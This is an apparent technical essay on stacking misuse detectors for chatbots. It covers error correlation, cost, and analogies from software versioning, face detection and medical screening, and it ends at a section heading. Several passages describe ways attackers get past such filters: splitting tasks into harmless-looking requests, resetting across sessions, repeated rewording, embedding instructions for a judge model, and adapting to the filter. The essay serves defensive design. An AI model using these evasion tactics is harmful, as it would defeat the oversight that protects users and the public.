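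and the recall and false alarm rate are those of a single check. For the detectors with 95% recall and a 47.5% false alarm rate, D is 0.54, so each check divides false alarms by 1.7. Reaching a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 17 checks. The lemma describes the long run, and the vote of 20 detectors comes fairly close to it.

The lemma also covers detectors as weak as centrifuges. With a recall of 53.3% and a false alarm rate of 46.7%, D is only 0.0086, and the same target takes about 1,070 checks. An ideal cascade of such stages would be only 71 stages tall, because atoms go up and down through the same machines many times, and collisions give them new speeds before each pass. A filter can't reuse a detector this way, so it would need about 1,070 misuse detectors with independent errors, which nobody has.

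### Training detectors on one another's mistakes

Boosting uses a training procedure instead of assuming that errors are independent. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that any learning method that reliably does slightly better than guessing can be turned into one as accurate as desired. People had tried the obvious approach of running a weak method many times and taking a majority vote, but Schapire credits Michael Kearns with a convincing argument against it.

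Schapire's construction trains three classifiers. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from a selection on which the first is right only half the time, so it can't succeed by copying the first. The third learns from examples on which the first two disagree. The three then vote. If each has an error rate of a on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³. Three voters with fully independent errors would have this same error rate, so choosing the training examples this way substitutes for independence. One round reduces an error rate of 40% to 35%. Six rounds, each combining classifiers built in the previous round, reduce it to 0.24%, using up to 729 weak classifiers.

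AdaBoost, a later and more practical version, trains one classifier after another and gives more weight each time to the examples that the last one got wrong. Its final verdict is a weighted vote, so it adds scores instead of gating. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, give the bound

training error ≤ exp(−2 × sum of γ²)

where γ is the amount by which each classifier's error falls below 50%. On a training set that is half misuse, classifiers with 40% error would need about 500 rounds to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. The balanced set matters, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 a classifier that never flags anything already has an error rate of only 0.01%.

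These guarantees require the weak method to keep beating chance on every reweighted set of examples, which is demanding because the weight moves steadily toward the hardest ones. For a misuse filter, the hardest examples would be the look-alikes, the misuse that resembles ordinary work, and any mislabelled examples. If no available detector can tell these apart, γ falls to zero and the improvement stops. Freund and Schapire warn that boosting can fail with too little data or with classifiers that are too weak, and that it seems especially vulnerable to noise. The bound also applies only to the training set, and an attacker can write something that isn't in it.

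One practical lesson from boosting is to train each later stage of a cascade on the harmless items that earlier stages flagged, as Viola and Jones did for their face detector in 2001.

### A user's messages as fresh draws

A company may have few independent detectors, but it often has many messages from the same user. Someone working toward a weapon or a break-in asks about different steps in different words, so each message is another chance for the same detector to flag them.

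Screening many messages from the same user is the closest a filter comes to sending an atom through the same machine repeatedly. A detector that flags 30% of a misuser's messages and 1% of an ordinary user's has too little recall to be useful on single messages. But if a company waits for 20 messages from each user and acts on users with at least four flags, it acts on 89% of misusers and about 0.004% of ordinary users, provided the flags are independent from one message to the next. The combined likelihood ratio is about 21,000, so if one user in 10,000 is a misuser, 68% of the users it acts on are misusers.

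The first obstacle is that some harmless users trigger the detector repeatedly. A security professional may do so every day for the same innocent reason, so a second flag adds little information to the first.

Attackers can also divide a task so that no single message looks harmful. The detector then flags their messages about as often as anyone else's, so each likelihood ratio is close to 1 and multiplying them adds little evidence. The messages are only informative in combination, so a monitor has to read them together. Pramod and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. A monitor built on the language model Gemma 4 26B had a recall of 80.7% when it read only the current message and 97.5% when it read the whole history. The same model had written the agent's side of these conversations, which may have made the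 harmful ones easier for it to detect.

A detector may also have few messages to check before an attack succeeds. Pramod and colleagues measured the gap between an agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the attacker's goal. The median was ten messages for split-up tasks and two for prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction arrives through a tool such as an email reader. With ten messages and a rule of three flags, the imagined detector would catch only 62% of misusers. In the median prompt injection, it would have too few messages to reach three flags.

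A user may reset the count by starting a new conversation. *Magnet* (2026) finds that attackers can build up a harmful capability through harmless-looking subtasks in separate sessions, and that checks on each session miss this because no single session shows the goal. The paper recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, which works only while the company can tell that the sessions belong to the same person.

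Independent errors also help the attacker. Someone who rewords a blocked request 14 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one version past a filter with 95% recall, if each attempt is independent. Counting blocked attempts against the account makes these repeated tries evidence of misuse.

### The price of a two-stage filter

With confirmation in series, every exchange goes through the first stage, and only the escalated ones go through the second:

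cost per exchange = price of stage 1 + escalation rate × price of stage 2

When misuse is rare, the escalation rate is almost the same as the first stage's false alarm rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, misuse can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the escalation rate. A designer can therefore set the first stage's recall very high, with extra false alarms as the only drawback.

If a probe that uses as little compute as those of Kramár and colleagues escalates 10% of traffic to a language model, the two stages together use about 10% of the compute needed to run the language model on everything. Reversing the order would save almost no compute, since the language model would have to run on every exchange. The order doesn't affect recall or purity, even when the stages make the same mistakes, because the set of exchanges that both stages flag is the same either way.

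To see when the cheap stage should come first, call the prices c₁ and c₂ and the shares of all traffic that each stage would flag e₁ and e₂. Stage 1 should lead if c₁ + e₁c₂ is less than c₂ + e₂c₁, which rearranges to

c₁ ÷ (1 − e₁) < c₂ ÷ (1 − e₂)

The stage with the lower ratio of cost to share of traffic cleared should run first. A probe that costs a ten-thousandth as much as the other stage should therefore run first unless it flags almost all traffic. When the costs are similar, the more expensive stage may belong first. For example, if one stage costs 1 and flags half the traffic, and another costs 1.5 and flags 1%, running the second one first gives an average cost of 1.51, compared with 1.75 in the opposite order.

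Noumi and colleagues give a related formula for dividing work between an expensive model and a cheap one. If the expensive model costs five times as much, it can handle up to 37.5% of the work before total spending exceeds half the cost of using it for everything. Their formula assumes that each piece of work goes to only one model. A two-stage filter runs both models on every escalated exchange, so at the same prices the limit is 30%.

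The formula for a two-stage filter also applies when a classifier defers only the exchanges in its uncertain middle band, which are then the escalated share. Deferring 8% of exchanges to Gemini 2.5 Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash on all of them. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. At that cost, the cascade could defer no more than 2% of exchanges if they were of average length, or a larger share if they were short. Prompts in their tests ranged from a sentence to about a million tokens, so a company estimating its costs should measure the escalation rate in tokens as well as in exchanges.

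## What shared errors do to the arithmetic

The stage counts so far assume that stages make mistakes independently. At the opposite extreme, a second run of the same deterministic classifier flags everything the first run flagged, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and purity doesn't change.

A language model that samples its answers can give a different verdict on a second run, so repeating it removes some false alarms on borderline items. But if the model flags a harmless item 99 times out of 100, it will almost always flag it again on the second run.

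### How much a small correlation costs

Two different classifiers usually fall somewhere between independence and duplication. If they flag shares p₁ and p₂ of some group of items, the share that both flag is

joint rate = p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this identity for the share of attacks that get past two safeguards. The identity is exact for any pair of yes-or-no verdicts. For confirmation in series, we need it twice, once for harmless items and once for misuse, and the two correlations can differ.

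Dividing the joint rate by p₁ gives the rate at which the second stage flags items that the first has already flagged. If both stages have recall r and false alarm rate f, the second stage's likelihood ratio among those items is

(r + c × (1 − r)) ÷ (f + d × (1 − f))

where c is the correlation among misuse items and d is the correlation among harmless ones. When both are zero, this is the ordinary ratio r ÷ f. When both are 1, it is 1.

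The two filters with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate reach 47% purity if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between their errors on harmless items nearly doubles the false alarms that pass both stages, from 100 to 199 per million exchanges, and cuts purity to 31%. A correlation of 0.1 cuts the second stage's likelihood ratio from 95 to less than 9, and purity to 8%. A correlation equal to the false alarm rate roughly doubles the false alarms that pass both stages, so the more accurate the stages are, the less correlation it takes to double them.

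Two stages can also have only a moderate correlation when one flags everything the other does. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, the correlation can reach 1 only if both stages flag the same share of items. Suppose a strict stage flags 1% of harmless traffic, and a loose stage flags that same 1% plus another 9%. The loose stage removes none of the strict stage's false alarms, yet the correlation is only 0.30. The identity also assumes that both stages read the same input, which isn't true if one stage rewrites the prompt before passing it on.

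Noumi and colleagues describe the overlap as copying. In their model, a judge sometimes repeats the first stage's verdict instead of forming its own. If it copies a share m of the flags it receives, its likelihood ratio among flagged items is

(m + (1 − m) × r) ÷ (m + (1 − m) × f)

In Noumi and colleagues' example, if the judge copied one in ten of the first stage's flags, its ratio would fall from 8.5 to 4.6 and the purity of the two-stage result would fall from 57% to 42%. If it copied every flag, the ratio would fall to 1. They call two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency".

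They define copying only for inputs that the first stage got wrong, which doesn't quite fit their claim that the ratio ends at exactly 1. A judge that copied every false alarm but rejected 15% of the real successes would have a ratio of 0.85 and would lower purity. The formula above assumes that the judge copies correct flags too. Under that assumption, the share copied equals the correlation if both stages have the same error rates.

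### Why separately built detectors share mistakes

Detectors can make the same mistakes even if they share no parts and their developers never talk. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why this happens with computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail together.

Some inputs are harder than others. Let the difficulty θ of an input be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs then both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

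average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Because a variance is never negative, separately written programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

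The gap is much larger when the difficulty is concentrated in a few inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) invent a case in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and each of the remaining inputs causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A random program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. The first program's failure is strong evidence that the input is hard, so the second has a 64% chance of failing too.

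For false alarms, θ is the chance that a stage flags a particular harmless item. Independence requires this chance to be the same for all harmless items, as it is for uranium-238 atoms. But a harmless request that resembles misuse is more likely to trigger a detector than a request for a cake recipe.

With N stages in series, the share of harmless items that survive is the average of θ^N across all harmless items. Raising θ to a high power shrinks small values much more than values near 1, so after many stages the surviving share depends almost entirely on the few items with the highest θ.

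### A thousand look-alikes in a million exchanges

Four stages, each with 95% recall and a 9.5% false alarm rate (a likelihood ratio of 10), reach 50% purity if their errors are independent. Now suppose that 0.1% of traffic is harmless look-alikes, which each stage flags 95% of the time, as often as it flags misuse. Each stage flags other harmless exchanges 9.41% of the time, so its overall false alarm rate is still 9.5%. Within each kind of exchange, the stages still err independently.

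| Stages passed | Misuse | Look-alikes | Other harmless | Purity | Purity with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 998,900 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 95 | 950 | 94,040 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 90 | 903 | 8,853 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 86 | 857 | 833 | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 81 | 815 | 78 | 8.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 77 | 774 | 7 | 9.0% | 91% |
| 6 | 74 | 735 | 1 | 9.1% | 99% |

The first two stages perform almost as well as independent ones, but the fourth multiplies the odds of misuse by only 1.8 and the fifth by 1.09. Because each stage removes misuse and look-alikes at the same rate, adding more such stages can never raise purity above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1%. Look-alikes make up 1% of the false alarms from a single stage and 91% of those that survive all four. The stages concentrate them along with the misuse, much as enrichment concentrates uranium-234 along with uranium-235.

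Adding scores or stopping early doesn't help, because misuse and look-alikes are equally likely to produce any given pattern of flags. With the same 1,000 look-alikes in the traffic, the purity achieved by a vote of 20 weak detectors drops from 51% to about 8%. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar limit for program versions that decide by majority vote. In one of their hypothetical cases, a few inputs each cause more than half of all programs to fail, so no number of versions can bring the system's failure rate below 5 in a million.

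The ceiling on purity depends on the number of look-alikes per misuse item. If there were 100 look-alikes per million exchanges instead of 1,000, the ceiling would be 50%. If an account ban required 99% purity, there could be only about one look-alike per million exchanges.

These look-alikes are an extreme case, since each stage flags them as often as it flags misuse, 95% of the time. If each stage flagged them only 70% of the time, its likelihood ratio for misuse over look-alikes would be 1.36. Purity would then have no fixed ceiling, but it would rise slowly. Four stages would reach 20% purity, and passing 50% would take eight. Reaching 99% would take about 23 stages, which would keep only 31% of the misuse.

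### Why pairwise tests can miss the problem

In the example with 1,000 look-alikes, the correlation between two stages' false alarms is about 0.009, but that figure alone doesn't determine how much shared errors limit purity. The recall, overall false alarm rate and pairwise correlation would be the same with no look-alikes if every stage flagged one half of the harmless traffic 12.2% of the time and the other half 6.8% of the time. In that case, four stages would reach 40% purity and six would reach 98%, compared with 8% and 9% with the look-alikes. Eckhardt and Lee were right to doubt that a single correlation coefficient could capture this kind of dependence.

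Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a different measure for AI systems that write, defend and test software. His coincident-failure ratio divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the look-alike example, the ratio is 1.08 for the false alarms of two stages and 11 when the calculation is extended to all four.

A company could therefore test its stages in pairs and miss the shared errors. In a random sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.01, which is more than the correlation the company is trying to detect. Counting the exchanges that all four stages flag is a much better test on the same sample. If the stages were independent, the count would be about one, and the look-alikes would raise it to about nine. The sample has to come from real traffic, because a collection of easy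 harmless prompts may contain no look-alikes.

### Common causes

Safety engineers often use a simpler model of shared failure. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines the beta factor as the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. If one false alarm in 100 has such a cause, adding stages can't bring the filter's false alarm rate below a hundredth of a single stage's rate. For stages with a 9.5% false alarm rate, that floor is 0.095%, or about 950 false alarms per million exchanges.

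The look-alikes in the example correspond to a beta factor of about 1%. According to Rausand, the checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. These sensors are devices such as gas detectors and pressure gauges, not classifiers, but an overlap of 1% would be at the low end even for them.

In the model, a failure affects either one component or all of them. It can't represent a harmless item that three out of four stages wrongly flag, which a company choosing a fourth stage would want to know about. Rausand also criticises how people use the model. They usually hold the total failure rate fixed, so any reduction in shared failures increases the independent ones in the calculation. But a developer who teaches a stage to clear harmless look-alikes should lower the total as well.

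Rausand recommends finding common causes by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or environment. The equivalents for misuse filters would include the same base model, training examples and written policy. Buying the second stage from another company removes only some of these similarities, because different vendors' models train on overlapping public text, as Ghanem notes. If the policy is wrong about what counts as misuse, every stage that follows it correctly will make the same mistake.

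Human reviewers can share the filter's errors too. Ghanem points out that a person who sees the filter's result before forming a view is no longer independent of it. To get an independent second opinion, a company could hide the earlier results from its reviewers or mix unflagged exchanges into their queue.

### Which shared errors do the damage

The harm depends on how the company combines its stages.

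| Design | Effect of shared false alarms | Effect of shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in series | Lower purity | Higher recall |
| Any-layer blocking | Fewer false alarms in total | Lower recall |

A series releases an item if any stage misses it, so it catches more misuse when the stages miss the same items. Suppose 90% of misuse is blatant and every stage flags it, while the other 10% is disguised and each stage flags it half the time. Average recall is still 95% per stage. Four stages in series keep 91% of the misuse, compared with 81% if the misses were independent, because the stages often miss the same disguised items.

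The same disguised items are a serious weakness in any-layer blocking. Four layers with independent misses would let through about 6 in every million misuse items. With this mixture they let through 0.6%, about a thousand times as many. But shared false alarms reduce how much harmless traffic this design blocks. Four layers with independent false alarms would block 33% of it, but if all four always flagged the same harmless items, they would block only 9.5%.

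An attacker will look for text that several layers miss. Noumi and colleagues warn that a text can contain instructions for the judge. These instructions might fool several language-model layers at once, but a word list or an activation probe would not follow them. Noumi and colleagues recommend giving the judge the text as clearly marked data.

The software theory mostly concerns shared misses. Littlewood and colleagues analyse a nuclear reactor with two protection channels, either of which can shut it down. This is any-layer blocking, which fails when both channels miss the same emergency. The same mathematics applies to false alarms in series, because in both cases harm occurs only when every stage is wrong at once.

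Deferral is different because each exchange gets its final verdict from only one stage. The second stage therefore needs to be accurate only on the exchanges that the first stage passes on as uncertain.

### Choosing methods that find different items hard

If shared difficulty is the problem, one solution is to build the stages in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the difficulty model to cover this. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance of a joint failure is

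average of θ_A × θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

A negative covariance is not a safe assumption. Ghanem shows that the covariance can't be negative if some common difficulty makes both methods more likely to fail. Littlewood and colleagues cite one negative value, from an experiment with deliberately inserted errors, but call that case contrived. Still, they expect two different methods to fail together less often than two products of the same method, if both methods are equally reliable on average.

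Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to spread a limited number of methods over a larger number of versions. If a system fails only when all five of its versions fail, and three equally good methods are available, using them two, two and one times is better than using them three, one and one times. By the same mathematics, a company with three kinds of detector and five stages in series should spread the detectors as evenly as possible to minimise shared false alarms. The result doesn't carry over to majority votes. When two out of three votes decide, a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

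Littlewood and colleagues note that a second method can be very different from the first but so unreliable that the pair does worse than two versions of the first method.

### What a further stage has to do

After four stages, the example has 81 misuse items left among 893 harmless ones, most of which are look-alikes. A fifth stage needs a likelihood ratio of about 11 on these survivors to reach 50% purity, and about 1,100 to reach 99%. The stage's likelihood ratio on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to whether it will reach either level.

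The table compares four possible fifth stages. The second has the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash on cyberattack requests. The other three have invented error rates.

| Fifth stage | Recall | Look-alikes flagged | Other harmless flagged | Likelihood ratio on all traffic | Final purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another stage like the first four | 95% | 95% | 9.4% | 10 | 9.0% |
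| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 14% | 0.3% | 290 | 39% |
| A classifier that almost never flags ordinary traffic | 95% | 95% | 0.1% | 490 | 9.1% |
| A check on who is asking | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.9 | 49% |

The stage with the highest likelihood ratio on all traffic adds almost nothing, because it removes items that the earlier stages have already removed. The check on who is asking flags half of ordinary traffic, so its likelihood ratio on all traffic is very low. But it clears 95% of the look-alikes, perhaps because most come from security professionals whose accounts the company has verified. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be too favourable, because look-alikes that have survived four other stages could be harder to classify than those in the researchers' test set.

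A company should therefore choose, train and test each later stage on the items that the earlier ones flag. It can afford an expensive check by the fifth stage, because the first four pass on fewer than 1,000 exchanges in a million. A fifth stage that costs a thousand times as much per exchange as the first would add about the same amount to the total bill.

Some look-alikes are impossible to distinguish from real misuse by text alone. A security consultant and a criminal can ask how to break into the same kind of server in the same words. To separate them, a stage needs other evidence, such as the account's history, proof of the user's job, or what the user does with the answer.

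## Earlier tests of repeated screening: face detection, software versions and medical tests

Engineers and doctors used imperfect checks in series long before chatbots existed, and some measured how much each extra check helped. Their results range from almost full compounding to almost none.

### A face detector with 38 stages

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that moves a small square window across a photograph at many positions and sizes and classifies each window as a face or not. The test set of 130 images had 507 faces and about 75 million windows, a base rate of roughly one face per 150,000 windows.

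Each stage is built from very weak features. A feature compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and the first one selected in training checks whether the eyes are darker than the upper cheeks. The features selected early had error rates of 10–30%, and the later ones 40–50%. Viola and Jones used AdaBoost, the boosting method described earlier, to combine the features in each stage into a weighted vote. They then lowered the stage's threshold until it passed nearly every face. Viola and Jones point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that this adjustment matters because most learning methods aim for few errors overall, while a stage in a cascade must almost never reject a face.

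A window that fails any stage is dropped at once, so this is confirmation in series. The first five stages have 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 features, and later ones have more, for a total of 6,061. For each stage, Viola and Jones set a minimum cut in false alarms and a maximum loss of faces, then added features until the stage met both targets. In their example, a two-feature stage passed every face in a validation set and 40% of the other windows, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The final results imply that, on average, each of the 38 stages passed about 99.8% of the faces that reached it and about 70% of the other windows, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

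| False detections in 75 million windows | Faces found | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 97% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 94% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 83% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 74% |

At 95 false detections, the whole cascade has a likelihood ratio of about 730,000. So weak stages can compound even when the base rate is far below that of ordinary chatbot abuse.

The cascade was also fast. Its first two stages rejected most windows, so the detector computed an average of 10 features per window. It was about as accurate as a detector by Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, which used one quick neural network to select windows for a slower one, and about 15 times as fast. A detector by Schneiderman and Kanade was more accurate, finding 94.4% of faces at 65 false detections compared with the cascade's 92.0%, but it took about 600 times as long.

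### Why the face detector compounded

The stages' errors were not independent. Viola and Jones trained the first stage on random non-face windows. For each later stage, they ran the unfinished cascade over 9,544 images without faces and trained on up to 10,000 of the windows it wrongly passed. Each new stage therefore learned to separate faces from windows that all the earlier stages had mistaken for faces, which became harder as the cascade grew. Viola and Jones note that deeper stages have higher false alarm rates at the same detection rate, and they compensated with more features.

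In the same paper, Viola and Jones trained two more detectors in a similar way and took a majority vote of all three. At the strictest setting, the vote raised the share of faces found from 76.1% to 81.1%, but at 50 false detections it added less than one percentage point, and at 167 it slightly lowered the share. They attribute the limited benefit to correlation between the detectors' errors. Training stages on one another's mistakes had worked far better than training similar detectors side by side.

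This method is harder to use for a misuse filter than for face detection. Any detection in a picture without faces is a false alarm, so Viola and Jones could label their examples with almost no effort. A flagged chatbot exchange could be real misuse, so someone has to judge each one before it can serve as a training example. Each stage also leaves fewer false alarms to train the next. The face-free images held about 350 million windows, but at the cascade's final false alarm rate only about 440 would remain to train another stage.

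Faces are also visible in the pixels, so a stage with enough features can usually find some difference between a face and a look-alike. A misuse filter can't always find such a difference between a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it.

Convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from images, replaced the Viola–Jones detector during the 2010s. The 2001 detector was designed for upright faces seen from the front, and the networks were much better at detecting faces that were turned, tilted or partly hidden. Faster graphics processors also made it less important to save computation on every window. Some early neural detectors still worked in stages. Kramár and colleagues cite Viola and Jones as a forerunner of their own two-level misuse classifier.

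### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of the same program without consulting each other, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently, but Eckhardt and Lee's theory gave reason to doubt this. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

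Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

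Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two of them.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than this average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. If the programs had been two screening stages in series and these failures had been false alarms, the California program would have removed none of the Virginia program's false alarms.

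The programmers had made similar mistakes about the difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its process was casual, its programmers came from a classroom, its testing was insufficient and its program was too small. Six teams had followed stricter rules in their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

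In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to test independence, and its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities had also rejected independence, and one of the critics had been on that team.

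The reply is convincing on independence. A better process might still have reduced shared failures, as the critics argued, but they had no measurements to show it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would probably make little difference.

Extra versions did greatly reduce failures, and Knight and Leveson had never claimed otherwise. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 0.004%. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001%.

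Forty years later, the result still holds when AI writes the programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment that gave the original specification to coding agents built on models from several companies. The 200 entry tests were passed by 48 versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. There were 146 pairs of versions written in different languages in which both versions sometimes failed, and in 81 of those pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

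Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence for using several versions. But the average overstates the benefit, because one version failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single versions average only 173 failures. Voting was very good at suppressing that version's failures. The trios that still failed did so mostly on the same 419 or so inputs, because at least two of their three members shared a mistake.

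The common specification is like a misuse filter's written policy, and using a different vendor or programming language didn't prevent programs from misreading it in the same way. But every answer from these programs could be checked against a reference version. Nobody has one for misuse, so a company has to define an error before it can count the errors its screening stages share.

### Repeating a medical test or measuring something else

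Doctors often confirm one positive test with another, and medical statisticians have long known that the two tests' errors may be correlated. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) traces a standard way of accounting for this to Vacek, who in 1985 added a covariance term to the product of the two tests' rates. This is another form of the joint-rate formula from the previous section. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) applies the same approach to tests for infections in pigs and cattle.

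Fanshawe and colleagues use data on 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice to show how much shared errors can matter. The first test, which looked for blood, flagged 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it, a likelihood ratio of about 9. If the errors were independent, only about 11 of those 129 patients without cancer would have tested positive again, but 63 did. Someone who bleeds for a harmless reason may well still be bleeding at the next test. The second test's likelihood ratio among patients already flagged was only 1.8, and requiring two positives raised purity from 6.5% to 11%, compared with about 42% if the errors had been independent. Ten cancers are too few to measure recall well, but there are enough false alarms to show that the errors are shared.

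Screening newborns for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestive system, shows what a different signal can add. Programmes start by measuring a protein called IRT in a dried blood spot. IRT is high in most affected babies, but also in many premature ones. Sadik, Pérez de Algaba and colleagues (2019), in *Initial Evaluation of Prospective and Parallel Assessments of Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, ran two protocols side by side on 68,502 Spanish newborns, 14 of whom had the disease, a base rate of about 1 in 4,900. One protocol measured IRT again in a second sample a few weeks later. The other measured a second protein, PAP, in the first sample, and required a second IRT measurement only if PAP was also high.

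| Protocol | Second samples requested | Babies referred | Cases found | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT, then IRT again | 613 | 93 | 14 of 14 | 15% |
| IRT, then PAP, then IRT again | 241 | 35 | 13 of 14 | 37% |

Adding PAP cut the false referrals from 79 to 22, but it also missed one affected baby, whose PAP was normal. Confirmation in series usually misses some true cases. Sadik and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the two protein levels and applying one threshold to the product, which found all 14 cases at a purity of 39%. Multiplying levels is the same as adding their logarithms, so a very high IRT could make up for a normal PAP. However, they set the threshold using the same babies, so it may do less well on new ones.

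The comparison is imperfect because the PAP protocol has three checks, including the repeat. Repeating IRT by itself also cleared about 86% of the unaffected babies who gave a second sample, whereas the repeated stool test cleared only about half of its false alarms. IRT usually falls as a baby gets older, so the later sample contains new information. The nearest equivalent for a misuse filter is to check an account again after the user has done more.

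A stage that tests a different signal can also produce its own false positives. In *Improving Severe Combined Immunodeficiency and Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening* (2026), the second stage searched for 50 common genetic variants and reduced 1,433 babies with high IRT to 180. Of these, 13 had cystic fibrosis, 5 had an inconclusive diagnosis, and 162 were healthy carriers. A second genetic test would have confirmed the carriers' variants because they were real. Doctors separate carriers from patients by measuring the salt in the baby's sweat, which reflects the disease's effect on the body.

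HIV testing has the closest thing to an official rule for how many stages a filter needs. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks for two positive tests where at least 5% of people have the virus and three where fewer do, according to *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*. Each test must have a recall of at least 99%, with a false alarm rate of at most 2% for the first test and 1% for the others. If errors were independent, two tests that just met these limits would give a purity of 99.6% at a base rate of 5%. At a base rate of 1%, two tests would give 98% and three would give 99.98%.

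Real tests can fall short of these figures because some people's antibodies to other things also react with HIV tests. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* explains that such antibodies can make both tests positive, and that using a third test as a tiebreaker then leaves the result to chance. In its guidelines, the WHO therefore tells programmes to choose a combination of tests that minimises shared false reactions, as well as requiring each test to be accurate.

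### Screening people who try to get through

In all three fields, the items being screened did not change in response to the screening. With a misuse filter, some of the people being screened will study the filter and change what they write to get past it.

This makes a long series fragile. The first stage of the face detector used a single feature, and any window that failed it never reached the other 6,060 features. Someone who knew that feature could have tried to defeat the detector with make-up that changed the contrast it measured. Knight and Leveson tested random inputs, so their results also understate what an attacker could do. Only about one input in 800 made two or more versions fail together, but an attacker who found such an input could use it repeatedly.

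Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own techniques, which did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

The evidence on false alarms applies to misuse filters better than the evidence on recall does. Harmless users have no reason to look for text that triggers every stage, so harmless requests that resemble misuse should behave much like the bleeding patients and the healthy carriers. Attackers, however, try to lower recall. The face cascade kept 93% of its faces only because each stage passed about 99.8% of them. If attackers could get just one of 38 such stages to clear half of their requests, the cascade's recall would fall to about 47%, even if the other 37 performed as before.

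## Experiments on cascades of misuse classifiers

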